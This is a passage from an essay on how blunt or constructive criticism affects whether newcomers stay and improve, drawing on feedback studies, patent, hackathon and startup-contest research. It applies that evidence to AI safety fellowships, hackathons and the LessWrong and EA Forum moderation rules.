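| 20 points | 10 points | 30 | 75 | 22.5 hours |

Defenders of bluntness have the first row in mind, where strong people mostly stay despite it. The last row is also plausible, because strong people often have better options elsewhere. The ICLR withdrawals look more like the first row, while the patent study suggests that departures may have little to do with quality. Nobody has measured either figure for blunt wording itself, so the 10 points are a guess.

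The calculation also depends on how long the others would have stayed. If each of them would have submitted five more papers instead of one, the break-even in the middle row rises from 45 hours to 225, or more than five weeks of full-time work. On a forum where a moderator spends five minutes on each post, one more post from each of 75 people would take just over six hours to moderate, and the break-even would be 25 minutes per strong person.

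Defenders can fairly object that a strong newcomer who stays may never get in. The gate let in 50 of the 200 strong people, or a quarter. If their odds are the same next time, only about four of the 15 would succeed, and each would have to be worth about 180 hours of reviewers' time. When the number of places is fixed, each also takes a place from someone else, who may have been strong as well. So a fellowship with far more good applicants than places loses less by discouraging some of them than a software project or a forum that can take everyone who does good work. The field loses more than the fellowship does if discouraged applicants also stop applying elsewhere.

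More accurate selection would help less than one might expect. Even if all 100 places went to strong people, 100 of the 200 strong people would still be rejected, and the same 10-point effect would mean losing 10 of them and 80 others. The NIH near misses were in the same position as those 100, since their proposals were about as good as the winners'.

If reviewers' time is the main concern, conferences can save it in ways that don't depend on who is easily discouraged. ICLR 2027 limited each author to 20 submissions, and to one if the author had no eligible reviewer to offer. Limits like these don't make decisions more accurate, but they reduce reviewers' workload without making authors doubt their ability.

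## Criticism from a mentor

Stack Overflow's rewritten notices brought more newcomers back, but the newcomers' questions got no better. A mentor has a better chance of improving someone's work, because they see the next draft and can explain what they meant. Their criticism can also do more damage than a stranger's, since the newcomer respects them and may need a reference from them. For about a century, psychologists have studied when criticism improves work, but they mostly haven't asked who stays.

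### Feedback that makes work worse

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled much of the research on feedback in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). It covers 607 comparisons, with 23,663 observations in all, between people who got information about how well they were doing a task and people who got none. Feedback helped on average, and the typical person who got it did better than about 66% of those who didn't. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who got feedback did worse.

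Chance couldn't explain so many bad results. The difference between positive and negative feedback couldn't either, since Kluger and DeNisi found no evidence that telling people they had failed worked any better or worse, on average, than telling them they had succeeded.

Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), explain the variation in feedback's effects by what it makes people think about. Someone thinking about the task compares their work with a goal and tries to close the gap. Someone thinking about themselves has less attention left for the work, and may also be upset. On this account, praise and insults carry the same risk, because both are about the person. The pooled studies fit this, since feedback containing either praise or destructive criticism improved performance less than feedback containing neither. Feedback helped more when people also had a clear goal.

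In the analysis, feedback helped more when the task was familiar or simple, so the people who probably needed it most gained the least. This is a bad result for newcomers, because a first research project is neither familiar nor simple.

However, the pooled studies varied widely. According to Schools Week's *Research*, they covered topics such as whether workers wore ear protection and how hockey players body-checked each other. Only 19 of the 131 studies took place in schools, and most of those were about classroom behaviour, not learning. Performance is also a different outcome from retention. A person who quits after harsh feedback usually has no later performance to measure, so a study of performance can miss the most serious harm.

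*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments, with 1,306 people, that tested learning directly. Three of the six confirmed an earlier finding that people tune out after hearing that they have failed, and so learn less. If that also happens in research, a newcomer whose mentor only points out what is wrong may stop listening before the useful part.

### What newcomers ask for

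Newcomers may also want different feedback than experienced people do. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, asked 87 American students of French how much they would like a teacher who focused on what they did well and one who focused on their mistakes and how to fix them. On a seven-point scale, students in advanced classes rated the critical teacher 5.45 and the encouraging one 4.25. Beginners rated them almost the same, 4.92 and 4.96.

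Most novices chose criticism when they could have only one kind of feedback. In a second study, 81 students listed what they did for the environment and could then ask a consultant about either their effective habits or their ineffective ones. Of those active in environmental groups, 92% asked about the ineffective habits, and so did 74% of the other students.

What the students asked for was a poor guide to how they would respond. Two weeks later, Finkelstein and Fishbach sent each of them invented feedback, chosen at random. Some read that their recycling saved materials and energy. Others read that it was ineffective, because some items are hard to recycle, and that they should sort things more carefully. The students then said how much of a possible $25 lottery prize they would give to Greenpeace. These are the average amounts:

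| | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Active in environmental groups | $2.92 | $8.53 |
| Other students | $8.31 | $1.24 |

Finkelstein and Fishbach think novices use feedback to decide how committed they are. Novices take praise as a sign that the goal is worthwhile and within reach. People who are already committed use feedback to judge their progress, so they take criticism as a reason to try harder and praise as a sign that they have done enough.

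This should worry a mentor who asks newcomers whether they want honest feedback. Most will sincerely say yes, and some may still do less after getting it. But each figure in the table comes from only about 20 people, and giving money to Greenpeace is very different from revising a research plan.

In a later experiment with 53 women, Finkelstein and Fishbach varied the answer options in a questionnaire so that some felt they looked after their nails often and others felt they rarely did, whatever their real habits. The women who felt experienced would pay more for a manicure after criticism than after praise ($19.77 against $11.67), and the others would pay less ($12.47 against $17.47). If feeling experienced is what matters, a mentor might make criticism easier to use by first pointing out, truthfully, which parts of the job the newcomer can already do. This is an inference from a study of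 manicures, and nobody seems to have tested it on researchers.

### High standards and a reason to believe

In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) studied a harder case, in which the recipient has some reason to distrust the critic. Black and White undergraduates wrote an essay and got detailed, largely negative comments from a White reviewer. One group got only the comments, and a second also got some general praise. A third was told, along with the comments, that the reviewer had high standards and believed they could meet them, a combination now known as "wise feedback".

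According to the summary in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014), praise made no difference to how Black students took the criticism. With wise feedback, they suspected less bias from the reviewer and said they were more motivated to revise. White students reacted much the same either way. Follow-up studies found that neither half of the message worked alone. High standards by themselves leave people worrying that they will fall short, and "you can do better" by itself may suggest that the critic is hoping for mediocrity.

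Those studies took place in a laboratory and measured only what students said about their motivation. Yeager and colleagues tried the idea in a school, with 44 pupils aged 12 and 13 who had written essays about a personal hero. Their teachers, all White, marked the essays in the usual way, with suggestions and an average of eight corrections to spelling, punctuation and grammar. The researchers then attached one of two handwritten notes from the teacher, chosen at random. In one, the teacher explained the comments with "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them", and in the other with "so that you'll have feedback on your paper".

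Pupils could choose whether to revise. Among Black pupils, 64% of those who got the first note revised, compared with 27% of those who got the second. Among White pupils, the figures were 82% and 64%. Each group had about 11 pupils, so the gap among Black pupils amounts to four children. That gap was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, teacher and first-draft score, but the raw counts alone wouldn't be significant.

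The second trial, with another 44 pupils, is more informative because teachers required a revision, which let the researchers compare its quality. Pupils with the "high expectations" note acted on about 4.9 of their teacher's corrections, against 2.6 for the others, and the difference held for both Black and White pupils. Black pupils' revised essays scored 11.5 out of 15 with that note and 9.3 without it. Independent markers, who didn't know who had written the essays or which note the writer had received, also scored them higher with the note. The gain for White pupils was small enough to be chance.

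This is rare evidence that the words accompanying a criticism can improve the next piece of work. The researchers asked the teachers to make the criticism itself rigorous, and did not soften it.

A statement of confidence has to be believable, so a mentor can't add it to every critique. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with B and C averages, because they thought that an A pupil would see little to improve and that a D or F pupil wouldn't believe a note expressing confidence in them.

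*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) describes the one independent replication covered here, which randomly gave 94 undergraduates either a wise feedback message or a control message and did not reproduce the earlier result. Students in both groups trusted their university and instructors throughout, which may explain the failure, since wise feedback is supposed to work by removing suspicion. In Yeager and colleagues' trials, the gains were largest among the Black pupils who trusted their school least. The failed replication is still some evidence against the earlier result, because if the 94 students were split evenly, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average one on essay scores in the school.

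Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, call the earlier field experiments small-scale but say the benefits can be "transformative". They point out that all of the earlier work tested messages on students, and none tested whether teachers could learn to write them. They have built a roughly five-hour online course for teachers. Its largest pilot began with 36 teachers and compared their confidence before and after the course, without a control group, so we still don't know whether students do better work when their teachers are trained.

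How much wise feedback would help newcomers to AI safety depends largely on whether they resemble the wary pupils or the trusting undergraduates. Someone who has already won a fellowship probably trusts the people running it. Someone without a degree or contacts who gets a cool reply from a well-known researcher has more reason to wonder whether the researcher took their idea seriously. If these guesses are right, wise feedback would help people at the edge of the field most.

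### Help after the refusal

A mentor can also help fix the problem. The US Patent and Trademark Office tested this on inventors who apply without a lawyer. In October 2014 and October 2015, it randomly sent about half of 2,528 applications to a special unit and the rest to ordinary examination. The unit's 15 senior examiners had 40 hours of training in helping people who don't know patent law. They were to talk to applicants at every stage and, if they saw something patentable, draft wording the office could accept.

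Ordinary examiners also give written reasons for a refusal, so both groups got explained rejections. The main difference was the help that came with them. In one case from the unit, the examiner's first refusal listed several faults and invited the inventor to get in touch. The inventor asked for an interview, where the examiner went through the refusal and pointed out a template for the reply. The second version also failed. In another conversation, the examiner noticed features that seemed new and drafted claims around them. After one more interview, the inventor got the patent.

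Pairolero, Toole and colleagues (2022) found in *Closing the gender gap in patenting* that about 37% of the applications in ordinary examination succeeded. The unit raised women's chance of getting a patent by 16.8 percentage points and men's by about 6. Among first-time inventors in the United States, women gained 17.7 points more than men, which closed the gap between them. Applications fail only when applicants abandon them, so these are also gains in persistence, at least with the same application. We can't tell from them whether the inventors ever filed another.

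The examiners don't seem to have lowered their standards. The patents they granted were no broader than those from ordinary examination, and the examiners were no more likely to accept an application unchanged at the first reading.

It is harder to say which part of the help worked. Pairolero and colleagues emphasise the interviews. In ordinary examination 23.5% of inventors had one, and in the unit the share was about 5 points higher. But even if every extra interview had turned a failure into a patent, the extra interviews would account for only about 5 of the women's 16.8 points. The rest must have come from better interviews, clearer letters, the drafted wording, or the examiners themselves, whom the office had hand-picked. The results held after adjustment for the examiners' experience, seniority and past record of granting patents, but it is harder to adjust for how well they explained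 things.

Online communities have tried lighter kinds of help. In a controlled experiment that Morgan and Halfaker published in 2018, some new Wikipedia editors received an invitation to the Teahouse, a page where experienced editors answer beginners' questions. Invited editors were more likely to stay, in both the short and the long term. Because the experiment compared invited editors with uninvited ones, whether or not they visited, keen editors choosing to visit can't explain the result.

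Ford and colleagues (2018) ran a month-long programme on Stack Overflow that sent novices who were writing a question to a help room, where experienced users commented on the draft before it went public. The mentored questions scored about 50% higher than other novices' questions. Some of that difference may be a selection effect, if the novices who stayed for the advice were more willing to work on their questions. Unlike the rewritten notices, the programme gave novices criticism while they could still use it and before anybody had rejected them, which could matter to mentors.

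Zhu and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment on Wikipedia with four kinds of message to editors: praise, criticism, instructions, and friendly remarks. They found a trade-off between a message's effect on the task it addressed and its effect on people's general motivation to contribute. Newcomers and experienced editors also responded differently. A mentor whose criticism leads to a much better second draft therefore can't assume that the newcomer is keener to stay.

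### Mentors and research managers in AI safety

MATS gives every fellow a mentor and a research manager, both of whom can criticise their work. MATS (2026) told applicants for its 12-week summer programme that fellows usually define a project with their mentor in the early weeks. Mentors differ in how directive they are, how often they meet fellows, and whether they focus on the broad question or the technical details. The research manager checks in regularly, helps with stalled projects and comments on research plans. Some research managers also give career advice or help with a conference submission.

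The mentor has more power than the research manager over what happens next. About 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides who gets one based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones, which have usually been a research plan and a poster. MATS doesn't mention the research manager's opinion. If that opinion plays no part, a fellow can show the research manager a half-formed idea at little risk, while a mentor's doubts about the same idea could sound like a threat to the extension.

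Fellows could take rough plans to the research manager first, as the Stack Overflow novices took their drafts to the help room. When a mentor does believe that a fellow can reach a high standard, the mentor should be the one to say so, because the fellow knows that the mentor's opinion counts. MATS hasn't reported testing either suggestion.

SPAR has less room for this division of labour. According to yeedrag, a blogger who joined in autumn 2025, it is online and unpaid, and newcomers apply to particular projects, whose mentors interview the applicants who interest them. A mentor who sees someone only in scheduled calls has fewer chances to notice that a comment has discouraged them. At MATS the fellows share an office, meals and housing, so someone else may notice. Another inference is that an online mentor could make up for some of this by asking, at the end of a critical call, what the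 newcomer plans to do next.

MATS's published results don't show whether its criticism works. Fellows gave the latest programme 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10. At least half of them must have given the top score or very close to it, so it is hard to tell good critics from poor ones using these ratings. MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but its fellows are a small and carefully chosen fraction of its applicants, and many would have found such work anyway.

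MATS is well placed to run a better test because it already has reviewers who assess milestones without knowing which fellow they belong to. It could randomly assign half of the fellows to get comments on their research plans that include a standard, a specific reason for confidence and a next step, while the rest get the usual comments. The reviewers could then compare the two groups' posters. With about 60 fellows in each group, the trial would reliably detect only an effect of about half a standard deviation, so it might need several cohorts. It would also provide little evidence about people whom MATS never admitted, who are the most likely to leave.

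### One proposal, two critiques

Suppose a newcomer wants to build a lie detector for language models. The newcomer plans to have a model answer 1,000 questions, with an instruction to lie in half of them, and then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell the two halves apart. A trial run on 40 questions went well, except that the model sometimes ignored the instruction to lie, which the newcomer noted at the bottom of the proposal.

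The plan has a serious flaw. Every lie follows an instruction to lie, so the probe could get a high score just by detecting the instruction. A mentor could reply:

> I wouldn't run this project as planned. All your examples of lying come from prompts that ask for lies, so the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. We couldn't learn from a high score whether the probe works on a model that lies without being asked, which is the case we care about. You also don't compare the probe with checking the answers, so we couldn't tell whether looking inside the model adds anything.

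This is a blunt rejection, though a polite and well-explained one. It is a good deal better than most of what newcomers get. The second version gives the same verdict and the same two faults:

> I wouldn't run this project as planned. All your lies come from prompts that ask for lies, so the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. We'd learn nothing from a high score about a model that lies of its own accord. You also need to compare the probe with simply checking the answers. I'm holding this to the standard I'd apply to a published paper, and I think you can meet it, because you noticed and recorded the cases where the model ignored the instruction. Those cases are the test you need, so collect 50 of them by Thursday and see whether the probe classifies them as honest. If it does, we'll design the comparison together. If it classifies them as lies, it has only learned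 to detect the instruction, and you should drop this version. Call me if you get stuck.

The standard and the statement of confidence come from the wise feedback trials. The detail about the ignored instructions is meant to make the confidence believable. Yeager and colleagues did not test whether a specific reason helps, so this is an inference from their decision to leave out pupils who wouldn't have believed the note. The target of 50 cases by Thursday follows Kluger and DeNisi's advice to combine feedback with goals, and the offers of help follow the patent trial.

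Nobody has tested these elements together, or any of them on people proposing AI safety research, so the claim that the second version would produce better work or keep more people is an inference. Kluger and DeNisi's theory implies that critics should avoid drawing attention to the person, which "I think you can meet it" does. But the school trials suggest that the sentence helps anyway, at least when the person might otherwise suspect that the critic has given up on them. Someone who already trusts the mentor may not need it.

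A mentor who has no grounds for confidence should leave that sentence out. The faults, the test and the deadline are still useful without it, and the test may persuade the newcomer more than the mentor's opinion would. An invented reason for confidence would probably do more harm than a false "closer matches" message, because the mentor will have to comment on the next draft.

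## Judging at hackathons and contests

At a hackathon, people form small teams and try to build something, usually software, before a deadline a day or two away. *HackRep* (Halmans, Paganini and colleagues, 2026) collected 100,356 hackathon projects from GitHub. Based on when teams saved their code, the paper estimates that the average event lasted about 36 hours and the average team had three people. Teams at AI safety hackathons often write a research report, which may be the first work by a newcomer that anyone in the field reads.

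A panel of experts usually scores the projects against criteria that the organisers announce in advance. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) studied 592 projects from 73 hackathons, and roughly one in five projects won a prize. The other teams learn they have lost when the organisers name the winners, and whether they hear anything more depends on the event. Participants in one student hackathon rated its helpfulness at about 4.7 out of 5, but *Code for All* (2026), an account of the event, describes detailed feedback after the competition as crucial for future hackathons.

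Losing a hackathon is very different from having a paper rejected, because entrants have spent a weekend on the work rather than months and can see that most other teams lost too. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, warns organisers that most participants may have no interest in continuing their project, or may lose interest quickly. A team that stops the day after the judging may therefore have stopped for reasons unrelated to the judges.

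### What happens after the weekend

Nolte and colleagues checked GitHub and found that 35.3% of the projects had at least one code change after the event. By the sixth day 17.1% were still active, and after five months 3.6% were, or about 21 of the 592. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (Wilson, 2021) reviews a larger study by Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin, who followed 11,889 projects from American hackathons in 2018 and 2019. Only 7% had any activity six months after the event.

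Both counts predate AI tools that can write most of a project's code, and those tools might have raised or lowered the continuation rate. HackRep is recent and large enough to update the counts, but Halmans and colleagues don't report a continuation rate.

In the 592 projects, 54% of teams had written that they planned to continue, so at least half of all teams had planned to continue but had stopped by the fifth month. A general plan to continue didn't predict whether a team would, but a plan to find users, raise money or start a company did, at least among projects that lasted beyond the first week.

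Nolte and colleagues found that teams that won one of the few prizes at a large event were more likely to keep working in the following week, as were teams that had started coding beforehand. After that week, they found no link between winning and continuing, and teams lasted longer if their members had varied skills that suited the project. The first-week link may have little to do with the judges, since good projects are both more likely to win and more worth continuing.

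These figures are about projects, but whether people stay matters more for a field that needs researchers. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) describes five teams at Microsoft's company hackathon in 2017. Two of the five projects were going to continue, but with none of the people who had started them. Conversely, most of the teams that Nolte and colleagues studied included someone who had been to a hackathon before, so people do come back after dropping a project. Wilson points out that McIntosh and Hardin didn't look at what became of the participants.

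No study seems to isolate the effect of judges' criticism at hackathons. *Can participation in a hackathon impact the motivation of software engineering students?* (2024) compares students' answers before and after an event. Their average agreement with a statement about doubting whether to take part again rose from 1.35 to 2.06, but their overall motivation showed no statistically significant change. These doubts could also have come from the schedule or the team. Apart from the 2026 design-contest experiment on rude refusals, the closest evidence comes from business and design contests where some entrants learned what the judges thought of them.

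### Founders who learned their rank

In a new-venture competition, founders of young companies pitch to a panel of judges for prizes that average $73,000. The pitch and the questions each take five to 15 minutes. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2017) studied 4,328 ventures in 87 of these competitions in the United States. In 53 of the competitions, founders learned only whether they had won or lost. In the other 34, the company that supplied the judging software also emailed each venture its rank, both overall and on criteria such as the team and the technology. The competitions hadn't advertised this, so founders who wanted feedback couldn't pick the ones that gave it.

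A low rank is a blunt rejection, though a private one, and it comes with no advice.

Howell found that the gap in survival between losers in the top and bottom halves of the ranking was 8.6 percentage points wider where founders knew their ranks. Howell counted a venture as surviving if LinkedIn showed at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016. About two-thirds of the ventures did not survive by this measure, so Howell describes the effect as a 13% increase in abandonment. Most of the effect came within six months. The published version, *Learning from Feedback* (Howell 2021), also gives the 13% figure.

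However, the gap can widen because more of the stronger ventures survive or because fewer of the weaker ones do. Suppose that when founders aren't told their rank, 38% of losing ventures in the top half survive and 30% of those in the bottom half. If telling them changes those figures to 42% and 26%, the gap grows by eight points but the same number of ventures survive. Howell thinks something like this happened, and that the information encouraged near-winners to continue at least as much as it pushed the weakest out. That supports the suggestion by Bol and colleagues that funders should tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came.

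For the low-ranked founders, giving up mostly looks like a sensible change of plan. The judges' ranks predicted success even among losers, and even in competitions where founders never saw their rank. Moving up by a tenth of the ranking went with a 1.8-point higher chance of later outside funding, against an average of 24%. None of the low-ranked ventures whose founders didn't know their rank became a big success. Founders who gave up were no less likely to get leadership jobs elsewhere. Founders also sensibly reacted less to their rank when there were fewer judges or when the judges disagreed.

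The main reason for doubt is that women reacted more than twice as strongly as men. A low rank presumably carries the same information for both, so either the women overreacted or the men underreacted. Howell leans towards thinking the men underreacted, because men tend to be more overconfident, but can't estimate the long-run returns to giving up, which would help settle the question.

Howell (2020), in *Reducing information frictions in venture capital*, estimated from the same 87 competitions that winning a round raises a venture's chance of outside funding by about 35%. The effect was largest for ventures that ranked just above the cut-off and got no cash, so the prize money can't be the whole explanation. A founder who just misses has some reason, as the Dutch near-losers did, to be more pessimistic about the next application.

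### Written advice on a business plan

Rodrigo Wagner of the University of Chile ran an experiment with 88 young companies in Start-Up Chile, a programme that supports new ventures. Before the programme began, a panel of three experts gave 44 of the companies, chosen at random, written feedback on their business plans. The other 44 got none at that stage. According to SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation, the companies that got feedback were 50% more likely to be active four years later.

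This is the only one of the three studies that assigned feedback by lottery, but it is small. SSTI doesn't give the underlying shares. If 15 of the 44 companies without feedback were still active, 50% more would be about 22, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The same 50% increase would be stronger evidence if more of the companies survived. Wagner also counted a company as active if its website or its profiles on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook showed activity, which can continue for a while at a neglected company.

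Wagner's and Howell's results point in opposite directions, but the studies tested different things. Wagner's companies had already been accepted and got the experts' comments as advice, while Howell's founders had lost and got a number. The results could differ because of the acceptance, the detail of the feedback, or both. We also can't tell from survival alone whether the extra companies that survived in Chile were good businesses.

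### Star ratings for logos

In *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, Gross (2017) studied 4,294 contests on an online platform where small firms seek new logos and freelance designers can submit as many designs as they like. The contests offered $295 and drew 37 designers on average. Sponsors could rate each design from one to five stars while the contest was still open. They seldom wrote comments, so a designer who did badly usually saw a single star and no reason.

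Among designers whose first rating was one star, 69.5% submitted nothing more to that contest, compared with 38.8% of those whose first rating was four or five stars. But those who submitted again after seeing a poor rating often did better. Sponsors don't rate designs immediately, so some designers submitted a second design before seeing the rating of their first, which gave Gross a comparison group.

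| Rating of first design | Second design rated higher, first rating not yet seen | Second design rated higher, first rating seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 26% | 51% |
| 2 stars | 27% | 41% |
| 3 stars | 17% | 26% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 11% |

Part of this could be a selection effect, because designers who see one star and carry on are a smaller and probably more determined group than those who carry on without knowing their rating. Gross therefore also compared successive designs by the same person. When designers received a new rating at least as high as the one their latest design would get, their next design tended to be better. Lower ratings made no difference. Designers seem to have gained most from learning which of their ideas the sponsor liked, so that they could return to them.

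Quitting a contest after a one-star rating was usually reasonable. One-star designs won 0.4% of the contests that had a winner, and nearly three-quarters of winning designs had four or five stars. With 37 designers competing for $295, the average entrant could expect to win only about $8. Quitting one contest is also weak evidence that a designer left the platform, which had hundreds of new contests every week.

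Gross then simulated the contests under different rules. If sponsors rated every design, fewer people took part, but they produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as when sponsors rated none. Almost all of that gain came from designers improving, and driving out the weaker ones added very little by itself. When Gross let designers learn from ratings but not quit because of them, the number of top-rated designs rose nearly ninefold.

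Blunt rejection was useful in these contests mainly because designers learned from it. It also thinned out the weak, but that was worth little by comparison. The simulation assumes that designers stop only when another design would cost them more than they expect to gain from it. It leaves out designers who stop because a one-star rating hurt, so it may understate how many good designers bad ratings drive away.

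### Apart Research's hackathons

Apart Research runs most of the best-known hackathons in AI safety, which it calls sprints. By November 2025, it had held 45 of them, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports. If three people wrote each report, fewer than 1,500 participants would have submitted anything, although some of the others may have signed up and never taken part.

In June 2026 Apart and regional partners ran a hackathon for the Global South, with two sites in Mexico. AI Safety México reports that 106 people registered there, 65 attended and about 19 teams submitted 19 projects, for which the organisers had recruited 12 judges. The 41 people who registered but did not attend dropped out before the event began, so no judge can have discouraged them. None of the participants had done AI safety research before, and one project earned a place in Apart's fellowship.

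The published comments from Apart Research's judges are mostly about winners. In *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*, for example, one judge praises a project's "great execution and very clear writeup" and suggests looking next at how deceptive AI models might secretly cooperate. In its funding appeal, Apart promises participants expert feedback but doesn't say how much of it losing teams get.

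Teams that want to go further can write a longer blog post about their project. Apart Research staff comment on it and decide whether the team gets into the Studio, a four-to-six-week programme for turning a hackathon idea into a research proposal. The best Studio teams may then be invited to a fellowship lasting several months. Apart Research tells teams that they needn't continue after publishing the post. Detailed criticism therefore goes to teams that have already done extra work. A team that lost and heard nothing has the least reason to write the post, even if its idea was good.

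Few people reach the later stages. Apart had taken 45 hackathon participants into the Studio since December 2024. Since it began, Apart had supported 105 fellows and counted 30 placements at other organisations. We can't divide these figures by 5,000 to get a continuation rate, because some fellows never entered a hackathon. In 2026, for instance, Apart Research advertised a fellowship in secure software that anyone could apply for.

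Apart describes its approach as "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and says that letting people go after a sprint is a feature. This is a reasonable way to spend its money, since a hackathon costs it about $40 per person and a Studio place about $1,000. Whether it is good for the field depends on where the people it lets go end up, and Apart has published no figure for how many enter a second hackathon or join another programme. It says it used to collect little data on people at its local sites and is trying to improve.

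The missing figure matters more now that some fellowships suggest hackathons to the applicants they turn down. These entrants have just been rejected and will probably lose the hackathon too. A weekend project might restore their confidence or destroy what is left of it, and we don't yet have data on which is more common.

### A test an organiser could run

As the easiest first step, an organiser with several years of submissions could count how many people on losing teams submitted again within six months. This needs no experiment and would give AI safety hackathons a base rate, which they currently lack.

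The next step is to randomize how detailed the feedback is. Judges would score every project as usual, and the organiser would then pair losing teams with similar scores. Both teams in a pair would get the usual message, and a coin toss would decide which one also got a note of about 150 words naming the project's main flaw, its most promising part and one thing to try next. Judges would write the notes after scoring, so the coin toss couldn't influence the scores.

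The main outcome would be whether anyone on the team submitted to another event within six months. The organiser should also ask later judges, who wouldn't know which teams had received notes, to score those new projects, because Stack Overflow's fuller notices brought back more people without improving their questions, and the same could happen here.

The notes would be hard to test because a trial needs many teams. If 20% of losing teams normally came back and the notes raised that to 30%, the organiser would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Apart's historical average of about 11 reports per event, that would take more than 50 events. Its largest hackathon, in November 2025, had over 1,000 participants, and half a dozen events of that size might be enough if they produced one report for every ten participants. Smaller organisers could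 pool their results if they used the same kind of note. At ten minutes each, the 290 notes would take judges about 48 hours to write.

The organiser should decide beforehand what would count as success for teams with low scores. The low-ranked founders in Howell's study were mostly right to give up, but a company can take years of work. Someone whose first research report scores badly has spent only a weekend on it, and would learn a good deal about whether they can improve by spending one more.

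## First posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

Usually only a few judges read a hackathon report, but anyone can read a forum post, including people who choose participants for later programs. The best-known forum is LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to discuss how to reason well. Much of the discussion there is now about AI. The Alignment Forum, for research on making AI systems do what people intend, runs on the same software and database. The EA Forum is for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

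LessWrong's moderators tell new users that a first post is a bit like a job application. In 2023 one moderator wrote that the key question about a newcomer who wants to help with AI is whether they are likely to be able to contribute to AI safety. The moderator wasn't sure whether to encourage people who write weak posts to try again or to tell them that the work isn't for everyone. So a small moderation team with a few minutes for each post may be the first people in the field to judge a newcomer's work.

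### What happens to a first post

Until 2023, LessWrong's moderators let through most first posts that weren't spam. If they thought a post was bad, they often approved it and then voted it down. That year, interest in AI brought a rush of new users, and the moderators raised their minimum standard. On the scale they sketched, from 0 for spam to 7 for the work of top researchers, the minimum had been 2, which meant reasonably well written or at least earnest. It became somewhere between 2.5 and 4, where 4 meant that the author had got past beginners' questions.

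A moderator now reads each new user's first post or comment before it appears. To reject it, the moderator ticks one or more boxes, each sending the author a stock explanation, and often adds a personal note. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the team's 2023 announcement of the system, lists seven of the stock reasons, including beginner-level writing about AI, ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, an unclear introduction and muddled reasoning.

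These refusals are blunt but come with reasons, some much easier to act on than others. An author with an unclear introduction learns that the first couple of paragraphs should make the main point obvious, which is an hour's work. The rejection text for muddled reasoning lists several possible faults, from unjustified premises to misunderstanding how language models work, so without a personal note the author has to guess which the moderator meant. The usual advice is to read more, which could take weeks.

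An author who disagrees can message the team, raise the matter in a monthly discussion thread or write a post about it.

Once a newcomer is admitted, other users' votes affect how often they can write. The votes add up to a score called karma, and *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* explains how it restricts people. By default, new users can write three comments a day and two posts a week. The comment limit includes replies under their own posts, so a newcomer whose first post attracts ten questions needs four days to answer them all. Someone whose karma falls to −1 can write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. One person's downvote may be enough to cause this, and the moderators expected the rule to be unfair to some newcomers.

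In the discussion of *Rate limiting as a mod tool*, a critic objected that a user could seek out people with low recent scores and silence them by downvoting. A reply conceded that one person's votes shouldn't be able to restrict an established user. A rule that protected only established users would still leave newcomers exposed to this tactic.

LessWrong's moderators explain in *What's with all the bans recently* that someone can be making a sincere effort and the site can still be the wrong place for them. This attributes the rejection to poor fit, as the "closer matches" message did in the Indian hiring trial, though a newcomer may find that harder to believe when the evidence is a row of downvotes.

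### Text written with AI

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from using any text produced by a language model. Established users could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for the result and spent at least one minute per 50 words.

In 2026, LessWrong's moderators changed the rules to require that AI-written text go in labelled blocks, although people can use AI to lightly edit their own text (*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*). Software scans everything outside those blocks and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, whoever wrote them. The moderators said they would lower the threshold, and warned newcomers that they probably wouldn't accept a first post made up largely of labelled blocks.

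Suspected AI writing seems to have become a common reason for refusal. *A Letter to the Editor* (2026) is by a new member who read the refused posts to learn what the site didn't want, and was surprised how many the moderators had turned down as suspected AI text. Another user searched the list of refused posts and found that software had made the great majority of these refusals, with moderators applying the rule by hand in about a dozen cases in six months.

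Automatic refusal saves moderators a lot of reading, but its mistakes are particularly unhelpful, because a newcomer who wrote every word and is told the post looks machine-written has no fault to fix. Critics have also pointed out that the rule is harder on people who write in their second language and use AI to translate. They can put the translation in a labelled block, but that makes a first post less likely to be accepted.

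### The EA Forum and the Alignment Forum

The EA Forum has been gentler with newcomers. Its 2022 user guide says first posts are checked to stop spam. After a moderator approves one post or comment, the user's later ones go up automatically. The guide also tells newcomers that most people overestimate how strict the forum is, and that an imperfect idea is better than none. The forum has since adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits, partly because more new users were posting poor AI-generated material.

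It has also kept AI-written text on the site. Since July 2026, software has labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or left them unlabelled, and readers decide whether to read them. Authors can dispute a label. A mistaken label is annoying, but people can still read the newcomer's post.

The Alignment Forum is much more restrictive. Only members can post there directly, and the moderators invite people with a long record of alignment research to join. But anyone else can post on LessWrong, and a member or moderator may promote the post to the Alignment Forum.

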